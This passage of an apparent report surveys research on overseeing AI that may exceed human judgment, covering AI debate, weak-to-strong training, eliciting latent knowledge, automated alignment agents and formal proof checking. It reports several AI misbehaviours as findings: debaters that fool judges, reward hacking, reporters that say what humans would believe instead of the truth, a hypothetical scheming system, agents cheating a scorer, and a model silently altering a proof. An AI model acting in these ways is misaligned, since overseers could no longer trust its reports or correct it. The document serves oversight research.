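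Language models were less dependable judges. GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, but the small model Gemma-3-4B fell from 72.3% to 47.5%, slightly worse than guessing. Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though that could be due to chance. This matters because training by debate needs far more verdicts than people can give, so developers will want models to judge most debates.

### When a critic helps a weaker judge

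Elasky and colleagues studied when debate helps a model judge. One model proposed a solution to a programming problem or logic puzzle, and a critic could agree or disagree with it. A weaker model then judged whether the solution was correct. Unlike in Khan's study, the researchers did not choose an answer for either side to defend.

Hearing the critic as well as the proposer helped the judge in three of five pairings. The judge's score, which gives equal weight to recognising correct and incorrect solutions, rose by 7 to 16 percentage points, mostly because the judge accepted fewer wrong solutions. In one of these three pairings, the judge could solve only 12.5% of the logic puzzles alone and the debating model could solve 62.5%, so debate can help even when the judge is much less capable than the debater.

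In the other two pairings, the critic was no better than the judge at telling correct solutions from incorrect ones. The judges also checked much less once they had a critic, and summarised its disagreement when they should have verified it. Elasky and colleagues suggest that a critic helps only if it is better than the judge at assessing answers and the judge checks what it says. They present this as a hypothesis because they had only five pairings.

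A judge can check a critic's claim that a program fails by working through an input the critic names, but has only the critic's word that a research direction lacks promise.

In this experiment, a single critique worked about as well as a critique followed by rebuttals. That is convenient for an overseer with little time, but rebuttals might be more useful during training, when a critic could learn to win with false objections.

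### Training systems to win debates

Most debate experiments use models that were not trained to win. Training could make the debaters more honest, or teach them to fool the judge. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, tested this on competition-style mathematics problems. One model played both Alice, who wrote a solution, and Bob, who criticised it. A weaker model read both and voted eight times on whether Alice's answer was right. If six votes favoured her, Alice received a reward of 0.75 and Bob received 0.25. Training did not use the known answers, which served only to measure the result.

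When Alice trained without Bob, her reward kept rising while her accuracy peaked and then fell, because she learned to write wrong solutions that the judge accepted. This is reward hacking, or earning a high score without doing the intended task. With Bob, her accuracy peaked at 74.7%, against 72.6% without him, and stayed near the peak for much longer. A model trained on the correct answers reached 77.3%. Staying near the peak matters more than the two extra points, because a developer without correct answers would not know when to stop training.

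This result depended on limiting the length of Bob's critiques. In earlier runs without a limit, Bob wrote more and more and won almost every debate, because the judge favoured long text. Kenton and colleagues think debaters probably learn to exploit the judge by default in debate training. Limits of up to 150 words prevented this, but they also stopped Bob from explaining complicated objections. In a similar 2026 experiment by Wells and colleagues, critics learned to fool the judge with spurious criticisms even as the solutions became more accurate.

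The judge in Kenton and Janzer's experiment was also not much weaker than the advisers it judged, since it could solve about two-thirds of the problems itself. Engels and colleagues (2025) compared debate with three other oversight games. According to Elasky and colleagues, debate worked best at a given gap in skill, but every method did worse as the overseen system grew stronger.

### Arguments with a flaw that nobody can find

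Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano identified a more basic difficulty, the obfuscated-arguments problem. A dishonest debater may be able to build a long argument containing a mistake that neither debater can locate. The honest debater can be sure the argument is wrong, because its conclusion is false, but unable to point to the mistake.

Suppose the argument has 100 steps and exactly one is false. The honest debater can only guess which step to attack. In 99 cases out of 100, the judge will check that step, find it sound and side with the liar. The judge can't solve this by rejecting every long argument, because an honest argument with 100 true steps would look the same.

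The liar doesn't need to know where the mistake is either. In the chess example, the second debater could refute a false claim of checkmate by finding the right moves for Black. If those moves are too hard for either debater to find, the false claim may survive. The theoretical guarantee for debate assumed that this would not happen.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) proposes changing the second debater's task. The first debater, the prover, still breaks the argument into steps. The second, the estimator, gives the probability that each step is true instead of having to find the false one. In the example, the estimator can give every step 99%. By those estimates, the argument probably contains about one mistake, so the judge has no good reason to accept its conclusion. The prover can challenge an estimate, but to show that a step deserves more than 99%, it would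 have to know something about that step that the estimator doesn't.

Honest provers also face a stricter standard. They must justify an average probability of 99.95% per step to bring the expected number of mistakes in a 100-step argument down to 0.05. Some true conclusions will fail this test because nobody can support each step that firmly. Rejecting such arguments may be reasonable when the claim is that a new AI system is safe, but it would be wasteful when the choice is between two cheap experiments.

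### Judgments with no steps to attack

An obfuscated argument at least has steps to examine, but if a system ranks one experiment higher because of a pattern it can't put into words, its opponent has no reasoning to attack and the judge has none to check. A bluffing system can present the same unexplained ranking. If the rules require reasons, a debater with sound judgment could lose to one that invents a more plausible story.

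AlphaZero's queen retreat would be hard to defend in a debate. An opponent could object that it abandons a promising attack, and most players would agree. The only defense would be long sequences of moves. A strong judge might accept the retreat after seeing the game played out, but would have little reason to accept it after a debate about general principles. Two debaters that are copies of the same model could also share a blind spot, and then neither would raise the decisive objection.

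Systems that can't give reasons can still give probabilities. In the opening case, one system might put 80% on the first experiment producing the more useful result, and the other might put 50% on it. The team could later score both with a rule that rewards honest estimates. A common rule sets the penalty at (*p* − *x*)², where *p* is the stated probability and *x* is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Eloquence can't improve the score, which depends only on the stated probability and the outcome. A system that believes the chance is 80% has an expected penalty of 0.16 if it reports 80%, 0.20 if it reports 100%, and 0.25 if it reports 50%, so it does best by reporting what it believes.

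The estimator in the 2025 protocol can also rate a step as doubtful without explaining why. But the prover can contest its estimates, and the two then argue about smaller steps until they reach one that the judge can check. A tacit judgment about a research direction may have no smaller steps, so the team has to score the system's probability against what happens. That again requires running both experiments, after the team has agreed on what would count as the more useful result.

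Even then, a scheming system could give accurate probabilities until a false one served its purpose, just as the hostile oracle gives away the great prize to lead the player to the trap.

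## Training a stronger system under weaker supervision

Explanations and debate help an overseer assess a verdict that a system has already given. Developers can also try to train the system to give better verdicts, but someone has to mark its answers as good or bad, and people often can't tell which they are on the hardest research questions. Training might still work if the system already has more knowledge than the people marking its answers and the marks only have to show it what task to do.

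Suppose the team choosing between two experiments labels the better proposal in a few thousand past pairs, gets about 70% of them right, and trains a language model on the labels. A model that copied the team perfectly would also be right 70% of the time. But the model might do better by applying the team's judgment more consistently, as Goldberg's formulas did with clinicians' judgment. It might improve further because it was trained on far more research than the team has read.

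### Small models supervising large ones

Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, tested this idea at OpenAI with a small language model in place of the human supervisor and a large one in place of the superhuman system. The largest model in their series had used about ten million times as much computing power in its initial training as the smallest. For each task, they took three steps:

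1. They trained the small model on correct answers, then had it answer new questions. Its answers, mistakes included, are the weak labels.
2. They trained the large model, called the student, on the weak labels.
3. They trained another copy of the large model on correct answers. Its score is the ceiling, an estimate of the best the large model can do.

They then calculated the performance gap recovered, or PGR:

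PGR = (student − weak supervisor) / (ceiling − weak supervisor)

If the supervisor scores 60%, the student 75% and the ceiling is 90%, the PGR is 15/30, or 0.5. A PGR of 0 means the student is no better than its supervisor, and a PGR of 1 means it does as well as if every label had been correct.

In nearly every pairing the student beat its supervisor, but the size of the gain depended heavily on the task.

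| Task | PGR with weak labels alone | What helped |
|---|---|---|
| 22 sets of language questions, on subjects such as ethics and common sense | Often above 0.5 for the largest students | Rewarding the student's confidence in its own answers |
| Chess puzzles | Near 0 with the weakest supervisors, and above 0.4 for some small gaps | Using models of intermediate size as stepping stones |
| Predicting which chatbot answer people prefer | Usually about 0.1, and almost never above 0.2 | Letting the student first read the conversations without any ratings |

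The last task is called reward modelling because developers use the predictions as rewards when they train chatbots. It gave the worst results, and it is the task most like ranking research proposals, since neither has a clear criterion for a better answer. The extra reading raised PGR by 0.1 to 0.2. Burns and colleagues concluded that ordinary training on human feedback will probably work poorly for superhuman models unless researchers find something to add to it.

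The best addition tested on the language tasks was a confidence loss. Ordinary training penalizes the student whenever it departs from a weak label. The confidence loss also rewards the student for making confident predictions, even when they contradict the label. With the weakest supervisor and the strongest student, this raised the median PGR from about 0.25 to nearly 0.8. With smaller students it did slightly worse than ordinary training, perhaps because their predictions are less reliable.

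For the chess puzzles, the weakest model trained a somewhat stronger one, which trained the next, and so on. Alignment researchers have long proposed a similar chain, in which people align a system only slightly more capable than themselves and then use it to align its successor. The intermediate steps clearly helped in chess, but in early trials they made little difference to the language tasks and none to reward modelling.

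### Copying the supervisor's mistakes

A student can be more accurate than its supervisor only by disagreeing with it. Suppose the 60% supervisor and the 75% student give the same answer to 75 of 100 yes-or-no questions. Both must then be right on 55 of those 75 and wrong on the other 20. The student therefore corrected 20 of the supervisor's 40 mistakes, copied the other 20, and got 5 questions wrong that the supervisor got right.

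*Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition* (2025) gives a more general form of this relation, from earlier work by Charikar and colleagues:

student's error ≤ supervisor's error − (misfit − ε)

The misfit measures how far the student's predictions differ from the supervisor's labels. In the example, the supervisor's error is 40%, and the misfit and the student's error are both 25%. The two sides are equal if ε is 10%, which is twice the share of questions the student newly got wrong. An overseer could measure the misfit by counting disagreements, but working out ε in this example would require the true answers.

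Researchers have several explanations for why students correct more mistakes than they add. *From Linear to Nonlinear* (2025) describes a theory in which the student improves when it cannot fit the supervisor's mistakes. According to *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026), researchers usually assume that the student has more capacity than the supervisor, is more strongly restrained from fitting every detail of its data, or stops training before it has absorbed the errors. The paper also studies the effect of the number of examples the supervisor labels.

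The number of examples matters because, as Burns and colleagues point out, a student trained on unlimited weak labels should end up imitating its supervisor perfectly, with a PGR of zero. They saw signs of this in reward modelling. When the gap between supervisor and student was large, the student often improved at first and then got worse before finishing one pass through the training data. Stopping at the best moment would have raised PGR by about 0.05, but identifying that moment requires the true answers.

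Another remedy is to discard labels that are probably wrong. *Trust Functions* (Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi, 2026) trained a small network to estimate, from the weak supervisor's internal activity, whether each of its answers was correct. The student was trained only on the answers that the network rated most likely to be correct. In one case, a supervisor that scored 52.6% on multiple-choice questions produced a student that scored 87.1%, compared with 87.0% for a student trained on correct answers. On these questions, students trained on the selected answers did significantly worse than those trained on correct answers in only two of eight pairings.

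The same experiment shows that PGR can be high even when the supervisor has taught the student nothing. The student scored 79.4% before any training, which gives a PGR of 0.78. Uzunoğlu and colleagues avoid this problem by measuring improvement from the student's own starting score. By their measure, ordinary training on the weak labels recovered 87% of the possible gain in this case, and training on the filtered labels recovered 101%.

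The method needs correct answers from a related task to train the network. It worked when moved from one set of multiple-choice questions to another, but got worse when the form of the task changed, for example from multiple choice to chess. An overseer who trained such a network on benchmark comparisons and applied it to safety proposals would also be changing the form of the task. The network also reads the supervisor's internal activity, which nobody can record in this way from a person.

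### Reporting the truth or what a human would believe

Burns and colleagues list two ways in which their experiment may be easier than supervising superhuman systems. One is that their large models had probably read human answers to similar questions, whereas nobody has written examples of superhuman judgment. They found some reassurance in image recognition, where a student model that saw no labels during its initial training still did much better than its weak supervisor.

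They also warn that future models will probably be very good at predicting what people think and say, because they learn from human writing. The student models in their experiments had no comparable training in predicting the mistakes of small language models, and larger students copied fewer of those mistakes than smaller ones did. A system supervised by people might copy human mistakes much more easily.

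*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) explains this danger with an imaginary AI system that guards a diamond by controlling a vault full of machinery too complicated for the owner to follow. The system predicts what the vault's camera will show after each possible plan, then chooses a plan whose predicted video looks good to a person. A plan that lets a thief take the diamond would also look good if it made the camera show the diamond still in place.

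To predict that false picture, the system must in some sense know about the tampering. The owner would like to train a "reporter", an added part of the model that answers questions such as whether the diamond is still there. The only reliable training examples are simple cases in which the owner can see what happened. At least two kinds of reporter would answer all of these correctly:

- A direct translator takes what the system has worked out about the vault and puts it into human terms.
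- A human simulator works out what a person would believe after watching the video.

The translator and the simulator differ only when the video would fool a person. The translator then reports that the diamond is gone, while the simulator reports that it is safe. Christiano and colleagues can't say which one training would produce, because both fit the examples perfectly. If the owner labels even one example wrongly, the simulator fits better, because it reproduces the mistake.

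A system trained to judge whether experiments are valid could similarly learn to predict whether reviewers would find them valid. The difference would show only in experiments with flaws that reviewers miss, which is where they most need help.

It would also undermine agreement as evidence. In the earlier calculation, an overseer who was right 70% of the time could be 95% confident when an independent 90% adviser agreed. A perfect simulator of that overseer would always agree and be right 70% of the time. The overseer would learn nothing from its agreement but might still become more confident.

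Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, prove a version of this argument in a simplified mathematical setting. They call a system honest if it gives the answer it considers most probable, and robustly capable if it earns the highest possible reward however its circumstances change. If the evaluator makes mistakes during training that the system can learn to predict, every robustly capable system will simulate the evaluator. If the evaluator makes no mistakes in training but would make some elsewhere, the system may still simulate the evaluator, provided that training cannot favor one robustly capable system over another.

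Burns's student models learned from labels full of mistakes and corrected many of them. This is compatible with the theorem, which describes the end point of training, where a student earns the highest possible reward for matching the labels. Burns's students had limited data and short training, and were far from that point. Some of them moved closer to their supervisor's mistakes as training went on.

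If the evaluator makes no mistakes in training, the theorem shows only that a simulator is possible, not how likely one is. It also does not rule out methods that use more than the system's answers. Friedl and colleagues suggest studying feedback based on what researchers find inside the model.

Even an honest system could be wrong about research. It would give the overseer its best guess about which experiment will work, but nobody may know enough to make a good guess.

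### Leaving out the supervisor's labels

If the supervisor's mistakes are the problem, a developer could try to do without the supervisor's labels. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, had a model label its own training data by looking for answers that fit together. Their method gives a whole set of labels the score

U = α*P* − *I*

Here *P* measures how well the model can predict each label from all the others. It is the sum of the log probabilities the model assigns to each label given the rest. *I* counts logical contradictions, such as one label ranking answer A above answer B while another ranks B above A. The constant α sets the relative weight of *P* and *I*.

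The search begins with about eight random labels. At each step, the program picks an example, gives it the label to which the model assigns the highest probability given the other labels, and repairs any contradictions. It keeps the change if the score rises, and sometimes even if the score falls, especially early on, so that it doesn't get stuck with a poor set of labels. The developer then trains the model on the finished labels.

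On judging solutions to school mathematics problems, this gave 77.0% accuracy, compared with 78.1% for training on correct labels. On common misconceptions, it gave 90.9%, compared with 92.0%. On choosing the more helpful and harmless of two chatbot answers, it gave 68.0%, compared with 65.5% for training on human ratings.

Wen and colleagues also tested models on guessing which of two blog posts a man had written, a task models do much better than people. People were right 60% of the time. A model trained on its own labels was right 80% of the time, about the same as when it was trained on correct labels. Training on human guesses failed to bring out this ability, so a supervisor's labels can hide some of a model's ability.

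Finally, they used the method to train an assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet. On average, it scored about as well as one trained with Anthropic's human labels, doing better on chat and safety but worse on mathematics and code. Another Anthropic model did the scoring, so the comparison depends on that model's judgment.

The method can find only ideas that are already prominent in the model. When Wen and colleagues secretly defined the better of two poems as the one that mentioned the sun, the method did no better than guessing. This matters for research because a language model may represent whether a proposal sounds impressive more prominently than whether the experiment would work. Labels based on either idea could be perfectly coherent.

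In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) found several failures of this kind. They tested a method related to Wen's that takes less compute, along with other methods that use either no labels or only labels from easier tasks. When asked to judge the factual accuracy of political statements, nearly all the methods sorted the statements by political leaning instead. Most methods also became more than ten percentage points less accurate at judging mathematics when the prompt mentioned that somebody agreed with one of the solutions.

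Methods also struggled when dangerous examples were rare or absent. Canavan and colleagues trained methods on sequences of computer commands, 99% or 100% of which were safe, then tested how well each method could tell safe sequences from malicious ones. Only one method ranked a safe sequence above a malicious one more than 75% of the time; guessing would do so 50% of the time. That method learned from an easy task with correct labels, and it passed 75% only with the larger of two models. Developers who want to know whether AI systems are dangerous may also have few or no dangerous examples.

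The methods were also about as confident about political value judgments, which have no factual answer, as they were about mathematics. They could be similarly overconfident about research questions that a model doesn't know enough to answer. Canavan and colleagues could see the failures in all these tests because they had the correct answers. They warn that on tasks beyond human ability, the same failures could go unnoticed until they did serious harm.

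*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) offers a theory of why coherence helps. A pretrained language model is the best available summary of a huge body of text, so labels to which it assigns high joint probability are less likely to be accidents of a small data set. The paper adds that such methods are semi-supervised if we count the model's whole training. The model learned what fits together from human writing and may have learned mistakes that people share.

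### Anthropic's automated researchers

In the experiment behind its "alien science" warning, Anthropic gave nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 the alignment problem of raising PGR. The supervisor was an open model with half a billion parameters, and the student had four billion. The main task was to predict which of two chat answers people preferred, the kind of task on which Burns and colleagues had their worst results.

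Two researchers spent seven days tuning four published methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. Anthropic then gave each AI agent a different, deliberately vague starting point, such as reweighting the data, and provided a place to run experiments and a forum for sharing results. After five more days, the agents reached 0.97, at a cost of about $18,000. Without separate starting points, the agents soon settled on similar ideas and reached almost three times the human score.

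The human baseline doesn't show the best that people could do. The researchers were tuning existing methods, whereas the agents could invent new ones and worked for a combined 800 hours. The agents could also submit predictions as often as they liked to a server that scored them against the correct answers. They never saw those answers directly, but they used the scores to choose their methods, so their score of 0.97 may partly reflect a good fit to that particular test.

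Anthropic tested whether the two best methods worked on other tasks. The best reached a PGR of 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on coding, still double the human baseline for coding. The other reached 0.75 on mathematics but made the student worse at coding, apparently because it relied on the student's untrained guesses, which were much poorer for code. Anthropic also found that the agents had tried to game the scoring, and disqualified those attempts.

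A trial on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's full-scale training system brought no significant gain. In their technical account, Wen and colleagues report a gain of half a point, which could easily be noise. They describe the method used as one of the agents' top methods, with an earlier PGR of 0.78, while Anthropic describes it in its summary as the most effective.

That method estimates how likely each weak label is to be right. Suppose the strong model, before any training, gives a 30% chance that answer A is better, while the supervisor prefers A. If the supervisor is right 70% of the time on similar examples, the chance that A is better becomes 50%. If it is right 90% of the time, the chance becomes 79%. The method trains the strong model on these probabilities, then uses the model's predictions to estimate them again. On the Sonnet 4 data, the untrained model's preferences were too weak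 to correct many labels. Wen and colleagues suspect that they failed to bring out the model's knowledge, since they had asked it only to choose A or B without reasoning first.

### Better verdicts without a certificate

In all these experiments, somebody had the true answers. Burns's group used them to calculate the ceiling and the student's score, and Anthropic's agents used scores based on them to decide what to try next. An overseer who needs a superhuman verdict on a research direction has neither the ceiling nor the score. If the overseer is right 70% of the time and the system could reach 90%, training might produce any accuracy between the two, or one below 70%, and the overseer could not calculate which.

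A high PGR on similar tasks would be some evidence that the training had worked, but it is an average over many answers, so it doesn't identify which ones are wrong. With a supervisor at 60% accuracy and a ceiling of 90%, a PGR of 0.97 means that the student gets about 11 answers in 100 wrong. Even a student with a PGR of 1 would only match the ceiling model, which was trained on correct answers and still makes mistakes.

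An overseer who checks a system's verdicts unaided can't tell whether it is a direct translator or a human simulator, however long its record of success, because the two agree on the cases the overseer can check. The record has to include cases that the supervisors got wrong and whose answers became known in some other way. For example, in an arrangement called sandwiching, a laboratory could have people with little training supervise a system and have experts score it. This would show whether the system had surpassed its supervisors, but not whether it would also surpass the experts.

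Weak-to-strong training is a way to give an overseer a better adviser, but the overseer would still have to decide when to defer to it.

### Could this produce a judge of research projects?

Anthropic suggests that better weak-to-strong methods could train its automated researchers to evaluate fuzzier work. One of its examples is training Claude to scope research projects. This approach is attractive because agents could find a method on tasks where they can measure progress, and developers could then apply it to tasks where progress can't be measured.

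The plan depends on the method working outside the setting where it was developed, and so far results have been weaker in settings that differ more from the original. The best method did nearly as well on mathematics as on chat but about half as well on coding, and one of the leading methods brought no clear gain on a larger model. Research projects differ from the original setting more than any of these tests did. Wen and colleagues note that the agents' ideas tend to exploit features of particular data and models, and ask future researchers to develop methods on several kinds of task at once.

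Developers would also have to decide what the true answers are. If they used experts' ratings of proposals, as TASTE does, even a perfect PGR would show only that the system had learned to agree with the experts. If the supervisors share a taste for ambitious proposals that usually fail, the student could easily learn the same taste. Burns and colleagues found that supervisors' mistakes are more harmful when they are easy to imitate.

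Anthropic proposes another way to compensate for poor research judgment, which is to try so many ideas that choosing well matters less. This worked when a training run took less than two hours and a server scored the result. The agents did much worse when the developers instead had Claude write a large pool of specific ideas in advance, and many ideas that sounded principled failed in practice. Safety projects that take four months each and end without an agreed score allow little trial and error, so someone still has to choose projects well beforehand.

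Developers could test the suggestion now on research comparisons with known results. In the earlier contest over 45 pairs of methods, the researchers' majority vote scored 48.9% and the model trained on past results scored 64.4%. A developer could train the same model on researchers' guesses instead. If it then scored 60%, the PGR would be about 0.7. Guesses no better than chance would give the model almost nothing to learn from, so the supervisors would need to be somewhat more accurate. The test would also need many more than 45 pairs. It would show whether a model can learn from people to predict benchmark results better than they can. Developers can't yet calculate a PGR for predictions of a safety project's value, because nobody has a ceiling for that task.

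## Checking the result when the reasoning cannot be followed

An overseer can find out whether a conclusion is true without knowing how anyone reached it. In 1913 Srinivasa Ramanujan, a clerk in Madras, sent the Cambridge mathematician G. H. Hardy more than a hundred results, most without proofs. Ramanujan said that a goddess showed him formulas in dreams. Hardy couldn't check that, but he could try to prove the formulas. Over the following decades, mathematicians proved most of Ramanujan's results and found that a few, including some about prime numbers, were wrong.

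In 1938 the philosopher Hans Reichenbach distinguished between how someone arrives at an idea (the context of discovery) and whether anything supports it (the context of justification). The same distinction applies to the team choosing between two experiments. The team can't follow the system's reasons for preferring the training experiment, but if the team runs it and the model lies less afterward, the data support that finding whatever the system's reasons were.

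Of these checks, a formal proof leaves the least to human judgment, followed by measurement on held-out tests, which the system did not see while it worked. Replication by other researchers is usually weaker, followed by successful advance predictions and then expert reading.

### What a proof checker guarantees

Lean checks each step of a proof with a component called the kernel, which is kept small so that people can inspect it. Unless the kernel has a bug, a reader can accept a proof from an author they don't trust, even an AI system that might be scheming.

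This can save a lot of reading. One of the papers that OpenAI released in October 2026 is 199 pages long. It claims that the Riemann zeta function, whose zeros determine how regularly prime numbers are spaced, has no zeros with a real part above 7/8, which is a weaker result than the Riemann Hypothesis. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that the formal statement is nine lines long and uses the definition of the zeta function from Lean's standard mathematical library. Someone has also repeated the Lean check. A mathematician who only wants to know whether the result is true can read those nine lines.

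Somebody has to read the formal statements, because Lean can't check whether they match what their author meant. Suppose a developer asks for a proof that a program will never reveal a password. If the formal definition of "reveal" covers only what appears on the screen, the proof can be correct even if the program writes the password to a file.

The reader also has to check what the proof assumes. *Automation Without Understanding* (Park, 2026) describes two attempts to formalise an OpenAI model's May 2026 disproof of an eighty-year-old conjecture about distances between points. Lean's library lacked some of the necessary mathematics. In one attempt, an automated system covered the gap with placeholders that Lean accepted but that proved nothing. In the other, a team finished the formalisation by listing two deep theorems as assumptions without proving them, which at least let readers see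 what they had to take on trust.

A verified theorem doesn't show that the paper published with it is correct. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, describe asking GPT-6 Astra to turn a faulty proof into Lean. The proof was meant to show that *x*³ − *x*² − *x* + 1 is never negative when *x* is at least −1, but it wrongly factored the expression as (*x* − 1)(*x* + 1)². The model used the correct factors, (*x* + 1)(*x* − 1)², without reporting the change. Lean accepted the result, but this did not confirm the original argument.

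Their paper also documents the mismatch in OpenAI's Navier-Stokes release. At one point the written proof needs four extra derivatives of a function to bound a quantity, while the closest Lean theorem needs five because it uses a different argument. Bastounis and colleagues accept that the Lean code shows the theorem is true and make no claim about whether the written proof is correct. The mismatch doesn't affect readers who only need the theorem, but anyone who reuses a step from the written proof may be relying on something Lean never checked.

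### What reviewers have found in OpenAI's manuscripts

OpenAI gave its model about 4,000 open problems and published results on 372 of them. According to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026), about 42% of the main results have a Lean formalisation. OpenAI warned that some of the others could contain errors.

OpenAI withdrew three papers the next day. A sign error had invalidated an argument in one of them and a construction that the other two depended on. OpenAI also revised 14 others. Infobae credits outside experts with finding the error, but Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* reports the company's claim that an internal audit found it.

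Errors could spread further, because some of the papers rely on one another. Leech and colleagues point to a proof that no algorithm can decide whether every equation of a certain kind has a solution in fractions. The proof depends on two other new results from the release that nobody had confirmed.

They also wrote on 10 October that nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems. *What the Machine Invented* (2026) begins to check this for a selection of 38 groups of results, and lists 19 of them as having a formalised main theorem. It judges, for example, that the statement about a faster way to multiply matrices is faithful. But these judgments come from reading the text without running the Lean files.

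Reading the rest is slow. According to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026), Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London looked at thirty papers in his own area, number theory, and found only seven relevant and only one formally verified. Andrew Sutherland of MIT expects most of the results to be correct or repairable, but thinks some proofs will contain errors, possibly serious ones. He is concerned about the majority that have no Lean proof.

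Sutherland also wants OpenAI to publish the problems that its model failed to solve. Those failures matter for the unverified papers, because if a model produces thousands of faulty proofs, a few may be convincing enough to get past whoever selects papers for publication. They don't weaken a verified proof, which is valid however many other attempts failed.

### Proofs that nobody can survey

Mathematicians faced a similar problem in 1976, when Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved the four-colour theorem. The theorem states that four colours are enough to colour any map so that no two neighbouring regions match. Their proof reduced the problem to nearly 2,000 cases and used a computer to check them, which took more than a thousand hours.

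In *The Four-Color Problem and Its Philosophical Significance* (1979), the philosopher Thomas Tymoczko asked whether this was a proof. A mathematician can go through the whole of a traditional proof and see that the conclusion follows, but nobody could do that here. Tymoczko argued that belief in the theorem depended partly on evidence that the computer worked properly, so accepting the theorem meant allowing something like an experiment into mathematics.

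The philosopher Paul Teller replied that surveying is a way of checking a proof, not part of what makes it a proof. People also make mistakes when they check long arguments by hand, so traditional mathematics relies on fallible checking too. Teller's reply seems right about whether the theorem is true. In 2005 Georges Gonthier removed much of the remaining doubt by verifying the proof in Coq, a program similar to Lean. People could then trust Coq's small kernel, which others had already tested on many other proofs, instead of Appel and Haken's special-purpose code.

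The four-colour proof was unusual because people understood its strategy and left only the cases to the computer. AI-written proofs can be harder to follow. OpenAI's release includes a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how hard it is to find approximate solutions to certain problems. The day after the release, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) wrote in *The Mathocalypse* that the proof had a Lean certificate, but that humans had apparently understood almost none of the new proofs. His wife, Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for much of her career, found the paper unclear and full of unexplained references to earlier work.

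Park argues that a society which accepts such results still needs people who can understand them. "A proof is a product", he writes. "Understanding is a capacity." A country can store proofs, but understanding exists only in people who have trained for years, and it can't be rebuilt quickly once they are gone. Park is arguing for funding mathematics in the United States, so he has a conclusion to defend, but two of his examples support the general point.

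In one case, nine mathematicians checked the model's disproof of the conjecture about distances, simplified it and explained it in terms that other people could build on. In the other, researchers worked out how a small neural network added numbers on a clock face. It had learned to turn addition into rotation around a circle, and they were able to work this out because they already knew the relevant mathematics. People without that knowledge could have studied the same network and missed the method.

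Park also wants AI systems to put the claims that important decisions depend on into a form that a machine can check. He accepts that a valid proof can have false premises or answer a badly chosen question. Experts have to notice these problems, so formal checking creates work for them as well as saving it. Under his argument, a laboratory could still accept thousands of unread proofs if it kept enough people who could read the statements, question the assumptions and investigate when something went wrong.

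### Measuring a fix on held-out tests

Most alignment research has no theorem to prove, so the strongest available check is usually a measurement. In August 2026, Chen and colleagues at Anthropic judged automated researchers' work by measurement. For each of ten alignment failures, five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent repeatedly proposed a training method, used it on a small open model for about half an hour, and received a score before trying again.

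A method's score on each benchmark was the fraction of the gap it closed between the untrained model and a perfect result, much like PGR. The agents worked on three to five benchmarks at once and tried to raise the geometric mean of these scores. With scores of 0.9, 0.9 and 0, the ordinary average is 0.6 but the geometric mean is 0. A method therefore had to improve the model's behavior on every benchmark to get an overall score above zero.

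The share of the gap closed by the best methods ranged from 26% for sycophancy to 96% for reward hacking. Those figures are probably too high, because each is the best of many attempts. If 150 methods were equally good and their measured scores varied randomly with a standard deviation of about three points, the highest score would be about eight points too high on average. Chen and colleagues caught agents cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, and in 26 of those the agent had resubmitted the same model to try to get a higher score by chance.

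New tests remove most of this advantage. For each failure, the team withheld one benchmark from the agents, and the highest-scoring method beat the untrained model on all ten. Some of these tests were quite different from the originals. For example, agents working on prompt injection (instructions hidden in text that a model reads) were scored on a test in which the model also used software tools.

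The team then tested a leading method for each failure on models up to 4.7 times larger, and the methods still helped. The team also used Petri, an auditing program in which one AI model invents new situations and talks to the model under test. The trained models behaved better than the untrained ones in almost every comparison. When agents had only one benchmark to improve, their gains did not carry over.

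None of these tests required knowing why an agent chose its method. Agents had to describe each method in a short paper before they saw its score, and a second model checked that the description matched the code. This kept agents from inventing a better explanation once they knew the result. A reader can learn from the paper what the agent did, but can't be sure why it tried that idea before others.

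The team also collected 30 ideas from 28 researchers, who had worked in technical AI safety for an average of two and a half years. Each researcher had up to eight hours. Their ideas covered seven of the ten failures, and the agents' best method beat the best human idea on each of these after an average of 6.4 hours.

Chen and colleagues warn against reading this as a direct contest. The agents could revise their ideas repeatedly after seeing a score, but the researchers could not. The agents' result was also the best of about 150. Researchers at leading laboratories might also have had more time and stronger incentives.

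A separate comparison gives better evidence of the agents' judgment. In 30 runs, an agent began with one of the researchers' ideas, and in another 30 it chose its own direction. Both groups did about equally well. A good starting idea from a person seems to add little on problems where an agent can get a score every hour or so. This may depend on the problem, since separate starting points did help in Anthropic's earlier experiment.

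A test can miss effects that nobody chose to measure or that are too small for it to detect. The team rejected methods that clearly damaged the model's general abilities, but scores for following instructions still fell in all ten cases, by 9.5 to 12 points in five of them. The test had too few questions to reliably detect a drop smaller than about 11 to 13 points, so it could rule out a severe loss but not a smaller but still noticeable one.

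### Replication, predictions and expert reading

A team's own held-out tests won't reveal some mistakes, such as a fault in the program that scores the answers. Other researchers may find these mistakes if they write their own code and collect their own data. When the Open Science Collaboration repeated 100 psychology studies in 2015, 97% of the original studies had reported statistically significant results, but only 36% of the repetitions did. Researchers can repeat an experiment without access to the reasoning behind it, but they need a full description of what the original team did.

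Replication is a weaker check when everyone uses the same flawed measure. If a benchmark rewards models for sounding honest, ten laboratories can replicate an improvement that has nothing to do with honesty.

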